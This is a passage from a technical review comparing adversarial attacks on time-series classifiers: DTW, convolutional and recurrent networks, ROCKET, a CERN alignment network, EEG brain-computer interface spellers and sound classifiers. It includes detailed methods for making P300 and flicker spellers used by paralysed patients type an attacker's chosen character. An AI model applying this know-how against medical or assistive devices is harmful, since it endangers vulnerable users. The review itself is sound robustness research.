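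The target's loss was 88% as large as the source's under FGSM and 75% as large under BIM. Part of BIM's advantage over FGSM was therefore specific to the source, but BIM still harmed the target more than FGSM did, unlike in the untargeted accelerometer tests. However, the FCN closely resembles the ResNet. Its three convolutional layers have filters of length 8, 5 and 3, as in each ResNet block, and it ends with the same averaging step. The experiment therefore measures transfer within one model family, and it lacks a random-noise control.

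Short series were harder to attack, as expected if many small changes add up along the signal. Italian power demand, whose series are the shortest in the archive at 24 values, was the second hardest dataset to attack. In one example from it, FGSM fooled the classifier only once ε reached 0.3. Three of the six hardest datasets were simulated. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people design simulated series with large, obvious differences between classes, which small perturbations cannot remove.

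### Dynamic time warping

For many years the standard method for classifying time series was a nearest-neighbour classifier with a special distance measure. Comparing two series sample by sample works badly when the same event comes slightly later in one of them. For example, the stored series C = (0, 0, 1, 3, 1) contains the same bump as the new series Q = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0), but one step later. The squared differences are 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the Euclidean distance is √10, or about 3.2.

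Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one sample match several samples in the other series. The matching must start by pairing the first samples of both series and end by pairing the last, and it cannot skip a sample or go backwards. DTW finds the matching with the smallest total squared difference and takes the square root of that total. In the example, the first 0 of Q matches both zeros of C, the next two values match equal values in C, and the last two values of Q, 1 and 0, both match the final 1 of C. Only the last pair differs, so the DTW distance is 1. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses this distance instead of the Euclidean distance, with k = 1.

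Warping makes the classifier tolerant of shifts in time, but most attacks change the height of the signal. For a fixed matching, the squared distance is a sum of squares, which has a gradient. Suppose C belongs to a different class from Q. Raising the last value of Q from 0 to 0.1 lowers the squared distance from 1 to 0.81. An attacker can move every sample of Q towards the values it matches in C, find the best matching again and repeat. In 2018, Oregi and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of the classifier and, according to Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, fooled it on one simulated dataset.

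### Attacking through a student network

Karim and colleagues attacked DTW indirectly. They trained a student, a small convolutional network, to reproduce the target's answers on half of each dataset's test series. They then trained a second network, the generator, to turn a series x into an altered series x̂ that fools the student. The generator receives x and the student's gradient for a chosen class t, and its training minimises

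β‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖s(x̂) − r(s(x), t)‖²

where s gives the student's class probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. In the second, r raises the probability of class t to 1.5 times the current maximum and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the student gives (0.7, 0.3) and t is the second class, the generator aims for (0.4, 0.6). The researchers tried five values of β between 0.1 and 0.00001. They gave each x̂ to the real target and counted a success if the target had labelled x correctly and now gave a different label.

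In the black-box attacks, the student learned only from the labels the target assigned. In the "white-box" attack on DTW, the student also learned from the true labels and from class scores based on the distance to the nearest training series of each class. The white-box attack on the second target, an FCN, used no student and trained the generator on the FCN's gradients.

They report that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but they counted a dataset as susceptible if it had even one adversarial example. On the Trace dataset, with the first class as t, the direct attack on the FCN found one adversarial example and the other three attacks found none. With the second class as t, the direct attack found 37 and the others found between 1 and 9.

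The next table gives the number of adversarial examples for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | FCN, direct | FCN through student | DTW through student, with scores | DTW through student, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 796 | 103 | 247 | 249 |
| FordB | 868 | 761 | 223 | 238 |
| CinCECGTorso (heart) | 321 | 54 | 64 | 57 |
| EOGHorizontalSignal (eye) | 120 | 2 | 35 | 36 |
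| Wafer | 2,805 | 543 | 1,295 | 1,843 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that the FCN is more prone to attack than DTW. In their white-box tests it had more adversarial examples on 36 of the 42 datasets. But those tests attack the FCN directly and DTW only through an imitation. When both attacks went through a student that saw only labels, the order reversed, with more adversarial examples for DTW on 32 datasets, more for the FCN on 7 and equal numbers on 3. (The paper's text contradicts itself here, first saying that the FCN had more adversarial examples than DTW in the black-box tests and then that it had the fewest of all.)

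The white-box gap is therefore poor evidence that DTW is robust. The same FCN seemed far more resistant when it was attacked through a student model. On 37 datasets, this attack produced fewer adversarial examples than the direct one, and on FordA the number fell from 796 to 103. Karim and colleagues did not attack DTW directly, and it might look just as vulnerable as the FCN if they did.

The reversal does not prove that DTW is the weaker classifier either. The method sets no fixed perturbation budget, and the black-box perturbations against the FCN had a significantly smaller mean squared size than those against DTW. The results are also counts rather than success rates, so a classifier that starts with more correct answers can lose more of them. The paper does not report how often each student agreed with its target on unseen series, which we would need to know to separate the target's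 robustness from the student's poor imitation. Giving the DTW student class scores as well as labels made no significant difference, so a lack of information about the target was probably not the main obstacle. The student may have been the wrong kind of model to copy a distance-based rule.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

More recent work covers other families but mostly attacks each model directly. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) also train a generator, but against the target itself, so that it can later produce perturbations without computing gradients. They tested an LSTM, a transformer called PatchTST and a residual convolutional network on three two-class UCR datasets, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data. The table shows the percentage of test series whose label changed. The last column shows the better result from their one-step and iterated generators.

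| Dataset | Target model | FGSM | BIM | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | Transformer | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| PowerCons | Convolutional | 38.2 | 88.7 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | Transformer | 87.6 | 96.9 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | Convolutional | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Strawberry | Transformer | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
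| Strawberry | Convolutional | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 |

BIM changed few of the LSTM's labels on PowerCons, but a single FGSM step changed three times as many, and the generator changed six times as many. BIM must have missed perturbations that existed within the budget, so testing with BIM alone would overstate the LSTM's robustness. Testing with FGSM alone would likewise overstate the convolutional network's robustness on GunPoint, where FGSM changed 6.4% of labels and BIM changed 98.9%.

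Under the strongest attack in each row, the LSTM was the hardest to fool on GunPoint and Strawberry and tied with the transformer for hardest on PowerCons, while the convolutional network was the easiest on all three. These differences between models are much smaller than those under any one attack, and the test sets have only 150 to 370 series. The fooling rate also includes series that the model had mislabelled before the attack.

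Baronov and colleagues say their attack transfers between architectures, but they give no table of results by source and target. They describe a generator of one design that fools a target of another design after training against that target, which is not transfer in the usual sense.

Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *ReLATE+*, training 14 deep networks on six datasets from a related archive of multichannel signals, mostly recordings of human activity. They attacked every network directly with seven methods, using ε = 0.1 where the method has such a setting. They aimed to choose a resistant network for new data by finding a similar dataset on which all 14 had already been tested. On fully attacked data, the attack success rate against the networks they chose was 1.9% above that for the most resistant network for each dataset, but 16.3% below that for a random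 choice. The choice of deep network can therefore matter a good deal. The paper does not rank the designs, and it includes no conventional classifiers or transfer tests.

### Random convolutions, hybrid ensembles and pretrained models

ROCKET and its variants combine a convolutional first stage with a conventional classifier. The original method, from *ROCKET* (2019), slides thousands of untrained filters along the series. According to *HYDRA* (2022), it uses 10,000 filters by default, each covering 7, 9 or 11 samples, with random weights and random gaps between those samples. The method reduces each filter's output to its maximum and the proportion of positive values, and a linear classifier learns from these numbers. A faster variant, MiniRocket, uses a small, fixed set of filters.

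The proportion of positive values changes only when a filter's output crosses zero at some point in the series. Its exact gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with a decision tree, so a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute for it.

In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report direct gradient attacks on MiniRocket, without explaining how they obtained the gradient. They also attacked two convolutional networks, a temporal convolutional network and InceptionTime, on heart signals, gestures and speech sounds. PGD succeeded against MiniRocket on 80.4%, 72.6% and 91.5% of the series in the three datasets, and against InceptionTime on 84.1%, 76.2% and 87.1%. MiniRocket's fixed filters and linear classifier gave no consistent protection, but they did not test whether examples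 computed on a trained network would also fool MiniRocket.

None of these three recent studies attacks a pretrained time-series model or a hybrid ensemble, which combines classifiers that use different representations of a series. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) describes one such ensemble, HIVE-COTE, which contains 37 classifiers and was about as accurate as a ResNet. Mixed representations helped against transferred attacks on radio signals, so a hybrid ensemble might also resist such attacks if the attacker's source model does not use the same mixture. Pretrained models learn from a large collection of series before being adapted to a particular task. If the original weights are public, an attacker could use them to build a source model very similar to the target, so the transfer of attacks from the public model to its adapted versions would be worth measuring.

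### Why abrupt perturbations are visible

A small change is easier to notice in a waveform than in a photograph, because a jump stands out in a single line, while one altered pixel is hard to see among thousands of others. A sine wave of amplitude 1 with 100 samples per cycle changes by at most 0.063 from one sample to the next. FGSM with ε = 0.1 adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to each sample, so it adds a jump of 0.2 wherever the sign flips, which is over three times the wave's largest natural change.

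Gu and colleagues attribute the visible traces to low frequencies, while Baronov and colleagues describe them as high-frequency artifacts. Both can occur. If the gradient keeps the same sign over a long stretch, FGSM shifts that whole stretch up or down, a low-frequency change with a sharp edge at each end. If the sign flips at almost every sample, the signal becomes jagged.

A smoothness limit restricts how much the perturbation may change between neighbouring samples. How much this weakens an attack depends on the model. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are equal in size and alternate in sign. Without the limit, the strongest attack with ε = 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 to match them. If neighbouring values of the perturbation may differ by no more than 0.02, the strongest attack alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 and has a tenth of the effect. If the weights instead keep the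 same sign for long stretches, the limit weakens the attack very little.

Encouraging smooth perturbations has barely reduced attackers' success rates. Gu and colleagues tested an earlier attack that adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. Over their three models and three datasets, it succeeded on 81.0% of series on average, compared with 81.3% for PGD. On the gesture data, however, its perturbations were larger than PGD's for all three models, so the attack seems to have needed larger perturbations to make them smooth. A penalty is also weaker than a strict limit, because the attack can still make a sharp change where the benefit outweighs the penalty.

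Their own attack instead removes slow changes by deleting the lowest quarter of the perturbation's frequencies. It also concentrates on the stretch of the series that best separates the classes. In a test on heart signals with InceptionTime, deleting these frequencies cut the low-frequency part of the perturbation from 5.39 to 2.41 and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 82.6% compared with 82.5%. The perturbation sizes in the paper are far larger than its stated budget of 0.25 under the same measure, so they are useful only for comparing attacks. High-frequency changes may be harder to see in a noisy recording, but they would be obvious in a smooth one.

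A program may also detect perturbations that an observer overlooks. Kocal and colleagues looked for perturbed signals with a wavelet transform, which measures short-lived changes at several time scales. The method's detection rate for FGSM averaged 44.0% at ε = 0.01 and 92.7% at ε = 0.1.

### Limits taken from the instrument

Researchers can measure how much a sensor's readings vary without an attack instead of judging what looks natural. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) does this for a convolutional network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A bent crystal there steers stray particles into an absorber, but only at the right angle. As the crystal rotates, two monitors record particle losses, and the network uses their signals to detect whether the crystal has reached that angle.

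The researchers used recordings of normal operation to set limits on the perturbations. They allowed a disturbance shared by both monitors, which respond to the same beam, of up to 0.10 of each channel's standard deviation, plus separate noise of up to 0.02 in each channel. The network classified 93.9% of 296 unperturbed test windows correctly. PGD within these limits did not change the label of 79.4% of windows. This share fell to 39.2% when the limits were doubled, so the margin above ordinary noise was small. Further training on adversarial examples raised these shares to 86.2% and 57.8%.

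The experiment also shows that an attack on preprocessed data can make a system look more vulnerable than it is. The system standardises every window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adds zeros in front of short windows. An attack applied after these steps can alter the added zeros or shift the mean, creating an input that no recorded signal could produce. Such an attack seemed to leave the classification of only 9.5% of windows unchanged. The figure rose to 76.7% after Fink and colleagues discarded the impossible inputs and those that no longer fooled the full system.

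Even the 79.4% figure probably overestimates robustness, since PGD can miss adversarial examples. A variant of the attack on preprocessed data, which restored the zeros and standardised the window again, left only 66.9% of labels unchanged according to the same check.

A perturbation need not be smooth to meet these limits. Electronic noise varies independently from sample to sample, so a jagged perturbation within the measured range could pass for ordinary noise. In a trial on one recording, one such perturbation changed the network's label from correct alignment to a shallower, undesirable one across a run of overlapping windows, which could lead an operator to miss the right angle.

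## Brain signals: neural networks and feature-based pipelines

Researchers seldom attacked conventional classifiers directly in the experiments on accelerometers, radio signals and benchmark time series, but they did in work on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of voltages at electrodes on the scalp. In 2019 and 2020, researchers in Wuhan attacked both convolutional networks and older pipelines that compute features before classifying. Both were used in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands and are the only means of communication for some people with severe paralysis.

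### How a speller infers a character

A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its six rows and six columns one at a time, in random order. The user looks at one character. When its row or column flashes, the user's brain produces a voltage rise called the P300 about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. After each flash, a classifier estimates whether the EEG contains this response. The speller then types the character where the most likely row and column cross. A single response is hard to detect, so every row and column flashes up to 15 times, which takes 31.5 seconds per character.

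Another type of speller makes all its characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied both types in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*. Their flicker speller had 40 characters, with frequencies from 8 to 15.8 Hz. Looking at a character produces EEG oscillations at its frequency and multiples of that frequency. For each frequency, the speller generates matching sine and cosine waves, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of electrodes and the weighted sum of waves that correlate most strongly. The speller selects the character whose frequency gives the highest correlation. The method needs no training because it computes new weights for each recording.

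### Networks and pipelines

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked three convolutional networks that take filtered EEG directly as input. EEGNet has only about 1,000 parameters. DeepCNN has four convolutional blocks and many more parameters. ShallowCNN squares the outputs of its convolutional filters, averages them over time and takes the logarithm, so its features resemble the signal's power in different frequency bands.

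A feature-based pipeline separates these steps. The pipeline that Zhang and colleagues attacked in the P300 speller starts with 16 spatial filters, which are sums of the electrode signals, weighted to make the brain's response stand out. It then computes a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the filtered signals vary together and how well they match the average responses from training. A matrix logarithm turns this matrix into a list of features, which logistic regression classifies. An earlier version of this approach won a Kaggle competition in 2015.

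### Transfer between three convolutional networks

Zhang and Wu's 2019 tasks for the networks included detecting P300 responses to flashing images and identifying whether a person was imagining a movement of the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The attack was FGSM, except that it used the label predicted by the source model because an attacker would not know the true one. The perturbation limit ε, on normalised signals, was 0.1 for P300 and 0.05 for imagined movement, which gave signal-to-perturbation ratios of about 20 and 25 dB respectively.

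The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, in percent. Guessing would give 50% for P300 and 25% for imagined movement. In the last three columns, the source is a separately trained network, even when it has the same design as the target.

| Task and target | Clean | Random noise | Direct attack | From EEGNet | From DeepCNN | From ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
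| P300, EEGNet | 79.2 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 30.2 | 65.4 |
| P300, DeepCNN | 80.5 | 80.1 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | 67.3 |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 76.7 | 76.2 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 33.4 |
| Movement, EEGNet | 67.0 | 65.5 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 47.6 | 35.9 |
| Movement, DeepCNN | 53.2 | 52.5 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Movement, ShallowCNN | 75.1 | 72.1 | 17.3 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 23.0 |

Random noise of the same size barely changed these results, so nearly all the damage must come from the perturbation's direction. On P300, the direct attack reduced accuracy to about what reversing every label would give.

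How well adversarial examples transferred between networks depended on the task as well as the pair of networks. On P300, examples made on EEGNet easily fooled DeepCNN, and vice versa, but few transferred between either of these networks and ShallowCNN. On imagined movement, examples made on ShallowCNN transferred best to both of the other networks. Zhang and Wu explain the P300 result by comparing the perturbations' frequencies. Those from EEGNet were concentrated at 3 to 5 Hz, those from DeepCNN were somewhat more scattered, and those from ShallowCNN were spread almost evenly.

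Adversarial examples also transferred when the attacker had no access to the target model's training data. In one test, the attacker could query the target and record EEG from only one or two other people. P300 examples computed on EEGNet cut DeepCNN's balanced accuracy from 74.0% to 40.8%. For imagined movement, examples computed on EEGNet cut DeepCNN's balanced accuracy only from 51.9% to 44.5%.

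### Perturbations fixed before the signal arrives

FGSM needs the whole recording to compute the perturbation. By the time the recording is complete, its early samples have passed through the system, so the attacker cannot alter them unless the system stores the recording before classifying it. An attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance can add it from the start of the recording.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, computed such perturbations for the same three networks. They searched for one perturbation v, limited to ξ at every sample, that minimises the average over the training recordings x of log p(y | x + v), the log-probability the network gives to the label y. With ξ = 0.2, balanced accuracy fell to 50–51% on P300 and 25–26% on imagined movement.

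These figures are close to chance because a single perturbation tends to push every recording towards the same class. On P300, the networks labelled almost every recording as a response. An attack tailored to each recording can push different recordings towards different classes, which is how Zhang and Wu's attack reduced accuracy to far below chance.

An attack is harder when every electrode must receive the same waveform. Under this constraint, ShallowCNN still labelled 74% of imagined movements correctly, the same as without an attack, but EEGNet's accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. ShallowCNN may have resisted the attack because a spatial filter that subtracts one electrode's signal from another's cancels anything they share.

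### From networks to feature-based pipelines

Both 2019 studies also tested feature-based pipelines with perturbations computed on the networks. The first row of the table comes from Zhang and Wu, who averaged recordings in groups of ten and computed a perturbation for each average. The other rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used fixed perturbations. "Error feedback" is the brain's response when the user learns that the speller has made a mistake. "Common spatial patterns" are spatial filters whose output power differs most between classes. All figures are balanced accuracies in percent.

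| Target pipeline and task | Budget | Clean | Random noise | From EEGNet | From DeepCNN | From ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance features, averaged P300 | 0.1 | 89.3 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 55.0 | 69.6 |
| Spatial filters and logistic regression, P300 | 0.2 | 73 | 73 | 60 | 56 | 68 |
| Spatial filters and logistic regression, error feedback | 0.2 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Common spatial patterns and logistic regression, movement | 0.05 | 58 | 57 | 47 | 52 | 42 |

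The pipelines were more robust than the networks on P300 and hardly affected on error feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that the conventional pipeline was less robust than the networks on imagined movement, but their conclusion rests on ξ = 0.2, where random noise alone reduced the pipeline's accuracy to 27%. The smaller budget in the table better isolates the effect of the attack, since noise has almost no effect there.

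The most effective source model again depended on the task. DeepCNN did the most damage to both P300 pipelines, and ShallowCNN did the most damage to common spatial patterns. ShallowCNN was inspired by a version of common spatial patterns that works on several frequency bands, so the two probably rely on similar features, which fits the shared-features account of transfer.

### Computing gradients through a pipeline

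Zhang and Wu warned in 2019 that weaker transfer did not make conventional pipelines safe, because a different attack might work on them. Zhang and colleagues developed such an attack in the 2020 speller study. The P300 pipeline contains no neural network, but each of its steps changes smoothly with its input. Spatial filtering is a weighted sum, covariance adds up products, and the matrix logarithm is smooth for the matrices involved. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these steps to give the gradient of the final probability with respect to every sample at every electrode. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the pipeline in TensorFlow, a software library for training neural networks, which computes such gradients automatically. This method would not have worked if the pipeline had ended in a decision tree, because a tree's output changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient.

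Suppose a simplified pipeline's only feature is the natural logarithm of the power of one filtered signal, z. An attack that follows the gradient adds a perturbation of 0.1z, 20 dB below the signal, which multiplies the power by 1.21 and raises the feature by 0.19. Unrelated noise of the same power increases the total power by only 1% on average, which raises the feature by 0.01. The attack raises the feature about nineteen times as much as the noise does.

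This attack requires knowing z, so its perturbation cannot be fixed in advance. But the P300 response always follows the flash after roughly the same delay, and the speller's covariance matrix includes a measure of how well the filtered signal matches the average response. Adding a fixed perturbation shaped like that response therefore improves the match by the same amount for every recording.

An attacker can compute gradients through fixed preprocessing in front of a neural network, as with the Fourier transform in radio classifiers. Zhang and Wu tested a network that takes a spectrogram, a record of the signal's power by time and frequency. They computed the perturbation on the original EEG, and the network's balanced accuracy on imagined movement fell from 73.8% to 20.7%.

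### Choosing what a P300 speller types

For each user, Zhang and colleagues built one perturbation that pushes a recording towards the "response" label. They scaled the gradients from all the training recordings without a P300 response to equal length, combined them, filtered the result, kept 350 milliseconds of it and set its size. To make the speller type a chosen character, the attacker adds this perturbation whenever that character's row or column flashes. Because the timing determines the character, the same perturbation can be used for all 36 characters.

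The next table shows the results for two users, averaged over all 36 characters the attacker might choose. The numbers are percentages of 100 test characters.

| User | Flashes per row or column | User's character, clean | User's character, noise | User's character, attacked | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64 | 65 | 7.2 | 82.5 |
| A | 10 | 85 | 84 | 4.9 | 90.0 |
| A | 15 | 91 | 92 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
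| B | 5 | 79 | 79 | 10.7 | 71.3 |
| B | 10 | 91 | 89 | 6.1 | 86.0 |
| B | 15 | 93 | 91 | 4.9 | 90.7 |

The signal-to-perturbation ratio was 21 to 26 dB in the altered parts of the signal. Gaussian noise with the same energy and filtering had almost no effect. Flashing each row and column more often makes the speller more accurate, but it also gives the attacker more chances to add the perturbation.

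Results varied much more among eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. With a slightly larger perturbation, the speller typed the attacker's character 100% of the time for one person, 3% for another, and 55% on average. An average from only two users can therefore fail to predict how well the attack works on someone else.

### The flicker speller

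An attack on the CCA speller needs a separate perturbation for each of the 40 characters. Zhang and colleagues used gradient descent to find each perturbation, increasing the match between the EEG and the waves for the attacker's chosen frequency. The match score depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is difficult to differentiate in this case, so they maximised the sum of all the eigenvalues instead. Dividing that sum by the number of electrodes gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue.

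The test covered the eight users, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best without an attack. At about 25 dB, the speller typed the attacker's character 75% to 100% of the time on average for six of them, and 58% and 17% for the other two. Gaussian noise of similar power had little effect, but a plain sine wave at a randomly chosen character's frequency cut average accuracy from 87% to 68%. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from relying on narrow frequencies, which an attacker could exploit without any gradient. Under the optimised perturbations, the speller typed the user's character only 22% of the time.

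### Transfer between pipelines and users

In cross-model tests, Zhang and colleagues applied the P300 perturbations from the covariance pipeline to one that passes the spatially filtered signals directly to logistic regression. For the same eight patients, this second pipeline typed the attacker's character 38% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the covariance pipeline. Results for individual patients ranged from 4% to 100%. Both pipelines use the same kind of spatial filter, so this is transfer between similar pipelines.

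The flicker perturbations were made for ordinary CCA but worked better on filter-bank CCA, which applies CCA to several frequency bands and combines the results. Filter-bank CCA typed the attacker's character 90% to 100% of the time for all eight users, with an average of 97%, compared with 80% for ordinary CCA. For one user, the success rate rose from 17% to 90%. The perturbations probably contain multiples of the chosen frequency, because the waves they are meant to match do. Filter-bank CCA gives those multiples more influence, which may be why it was easier to fool. A plain sine wave, which has no such multiples, disturbed filter-bank CCA less than it did ordinary CCA.

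Perturbations made for one user usually fooled the flicker speller for other users but almost never fooled the P300 speller. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that all users share the same flicker frequencies, whereas the shape of the P300 response and the best spatial filters differ between people. The flicker attack also still works when it is delayed, because a delay does not change the wave's frequency, but the P300 attack quickly fails if the attacker mistimes it.

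All these attacks add the perturbation to digital signals inside the system, after at least some preprocessing. They need access to the device or its data connection, and most of the successful ones also need recordings from the user.

### Comparisons from 2026

A later preprint, *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026), compared the families more directly by applying the same PGD attack to EEGNet and two pipelines that use common spatial patterns followed by a linear classifier. One pipeline computes the patterns in a single frequency band and the other in eight. The test used brain signals from nine people imagining movements, with training and test data from separate sessions.

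| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Points lost, ε = 0.05 | Points lost, ε = 0.10 | Points lost, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59.4% | 5.7 | 11.0 | 25.7 |
| Patterns in one band | 58.6% | 6.5 | 13.3 | 33.5 |
| Patterns in eight bands | 61.7% | 5.3 | 9.4 | 24.4 |

At ε = 0.25, the single-band pipeline lost 57% of its correct answers, the neural network EEGNet lost 43%, and the eight-band pipeline lost 40%. EEGNet's loss falls between those of two versions of the same conventional method, so the result does not favour either type of classifier. But at ε = 0.5, the eight-band pipeline lost slightly more points than EEGNet.

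Bindra does not state which norm ε applies to, but it is probably L2. On the same dataset, Zhang and Wu's single-step attack reduced EEGNet to 15.7% with changes of only 0.05 per value, so an L∞ limit of 0.25 should have left EEGNet with far less than the 34% it kept in Bindra's test. The comparison also lacks a noise control for the two pipelines.

Two convolutional networks can differ more than that. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) also used this dataset, with an L∞ budget of 0.005. EEGNet and ShallowCNN were almost equally accurate on clean signals, at 57.4% and 57.7%, but PGD reduced EEGNet to 22.8% and ShallowCNN only to 42.4%. In 2019, with a budget ten times as large, both fell below chance accuracy, which hid any such difference.

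Rehman and Shafique also tested compressed copies of the networks. Removing half of EEGNet's weights left its accuracy under direct attack about the same, at 23.6%. Perturbations computed on the full network did 96% as much damage to the smaller copy as a direct attack, and those computed on the copy did 93% as much damage to the full network. The two networks' gradients had the same sign for 86% of values. If all the gradients were equal in size, that agreement would preserve only 72% of the effect on a linear score. The signs may differ mostly where the gradients are small and matter little.

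Other recent work covers transformers and large pretrained models, but its tests are not directly comparable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares six pretrained EEG models with one supervised baseline on ten datasets, under disturbances such as missing electrodes. *RobustSeiz* (2026) provides software for testing seizure detectors under noise and white-box attacks, but leaves large comparisons between models to future work. It sets ε on normalised signals, not in microvolts. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) presents an attack that computes perturbations on a public pretrained EEG model and transfers them to private models built on it, without querying the private models.

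## Environmental sound: convolutional networks and support vector machines

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and most sound classifiers convert these measurements into an image before labeling the sound. Researchers can then apply networks and feature methods designed for photographs to recordings of sirens, rain or barking dogs. An attacker can perturb either the sound or the image.

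### From a waveform to an image

A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, fades out the edges of each frame with a window function H, and applies a Fourier transform. For a signal a, frames of L samples and a new frame every u samples, the value for frame τ and frequency k is

S(τ, k) = Σₙ a(n) · H(n − τu) · exp(−2πikn/L)

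For their main comparison of sound classifiers in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) sampled city sounds at 8 kHz and used 50-millisecond frames that overlapped by half. Each frame has 400 samples, so a four-second clip of 32,000 samples becomes an image with 159 columns, each with 201 frequencies spaced 20 Hz apart. The image shows log |S(τ, k)|, which keeps the strength of each frequency but discards its phase, its position within its cycle.

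Other images rearrange the same information. A mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands that widen with pitch, roughly as human hearing does. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) condense those bands into fewer numbers. A wavelet spectrogram compares the signal with a short pulse that is stretched for low frequencies and squeezed for high ones.

### Two networks and two support vector machines

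Esmaeilpour and colleagues used three public collections: UrbanSound8K (8,732 clips in ten classes), ESC-50 (2,000 clips in 50 classes) and ESC-10 (a ten-class subset of ESC-50). They trained two convolutional networks from image recognition, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a linear support vector machine, and their own pipeline, which ends in a support vector machine with a quadratic kernel.

All four classifiers worked from two kinds of image. The pooled image adds together a Fourier spectrogram, an MFCC image and a plot of which moments in the recording resemble each other. The enhanced image starts as a wavelet spectrogram, which is recoloured and sharpened. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits it into a sum of simple patterns, and only the strongest half are kept. Finally, a denoising autoencoder, a small network trained to restore corrupted images, smooths the result.

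The pipeline's support vector machine receives features computed from the image rather than the image itself. The pipeline first divides the image into zones and describes each with 64 numbers using SURF, a method that records how brightness changes across small patches. It then groups these descriptions into clusters and represents each one by its distances from the cluster centres.

### Six attacks

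Four of the attacks use a network's gradient: FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and two versions of BIM, one that stops at the first success and one that continues for a fixed number of steps. The other two are for support vector machines. The evasion attack moves an input against the gradient of the machine's score. Label flipping corrupts the classifier by changing the labels of training examples. It does not alter the input signal, so its results are not evidence about adversarial examples. The paper also reports label-flipping rates for the networks but does not explain how the attack was applied to them.

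The table averages the paper's results over the three collections and two kinds of image. All figures are percentages of sounds that the classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | No attack | Four attacks on networks | Evasion attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 19 | 94 | 49 | 57 |
| AlexNet | 21 | 94 | 47 | 63 |
| Linear support vector machine | 35 | 65 | 93 | 94 |
| SURF pipeline | 25 | 49 | 60 | 64 |

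The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher averages for the attacks on networks, up to 67% for the linear machine. Attacks aimed at the networks fooled them more than 90% of the time in every test. The linear machine did no better against attacks aimed at it. For the SURF pipeline, the two attacks on support vector machines had rates between 58.15% and 71.64%.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues started from the view that support vector machines are generally more robust than deep networks, perhaps because they learn from fewer numbers. The evasion attack's 93% success rate against the linear machine contradicts this. The average success rate over all six attacks is lower for the linear machine (74%) than for the networks (80% and 81%), but only because four of the six were designed for networks. When attacks designed for a classifier's own family and attacks designed for the other family are given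 equal weight, the linear machine's average is higher, at 79% compared with 73% and 74% for the networks. The SURF pipeline has the lowest average under either weighting.

### Transfer in both directions

Attacks computed on the convolutional networks made the linear support vector machine mislabel 65% of sounds. The evasion attack, computed on support vector machines, made the networks mislabel 47% to 49%. Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that attacks computed on networks are more likely to fool support vector machines than the reverse.

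But the rates apparently include sounds the classifier mislabelled even without an attack, and the linear support vector machine made far more of these errors. Subtracting them leaves 29 percentage points for transfer from networks to the linear machine, 30 for transfer to GoogLeNet and 26 for transfer to AlexNet. The linear machine lost 45% of its correct answers, compared with 37% for GoogLeNet and 33% for AlexNet, a smaller difference than in the original rates.

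This agrees with the 2018 experiment on handwritten digits, in which networks were the better source, but it is much weaker evidence. The paper reports neither the size of the perturbations nor a random-noise control, so the network attacks may have changed the images more. The result for the Carlini-Wagner attack on pooled ESC-10 images also looks odd, because it fooled the linear support vector machine 94.01% of the time, compared with 60% to 72% in the other five tests.

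### The source of the pipeline's advantage

Under the four network attacks, the SURF pipeline's error rate was 16 percentage points lower than the linear support vector machine's, but it was already about 11 points more accurate before any attack. Its advantage was much larger under the evasion attack, where it lost 46% of its correct answers and the linear machine lost 90%.

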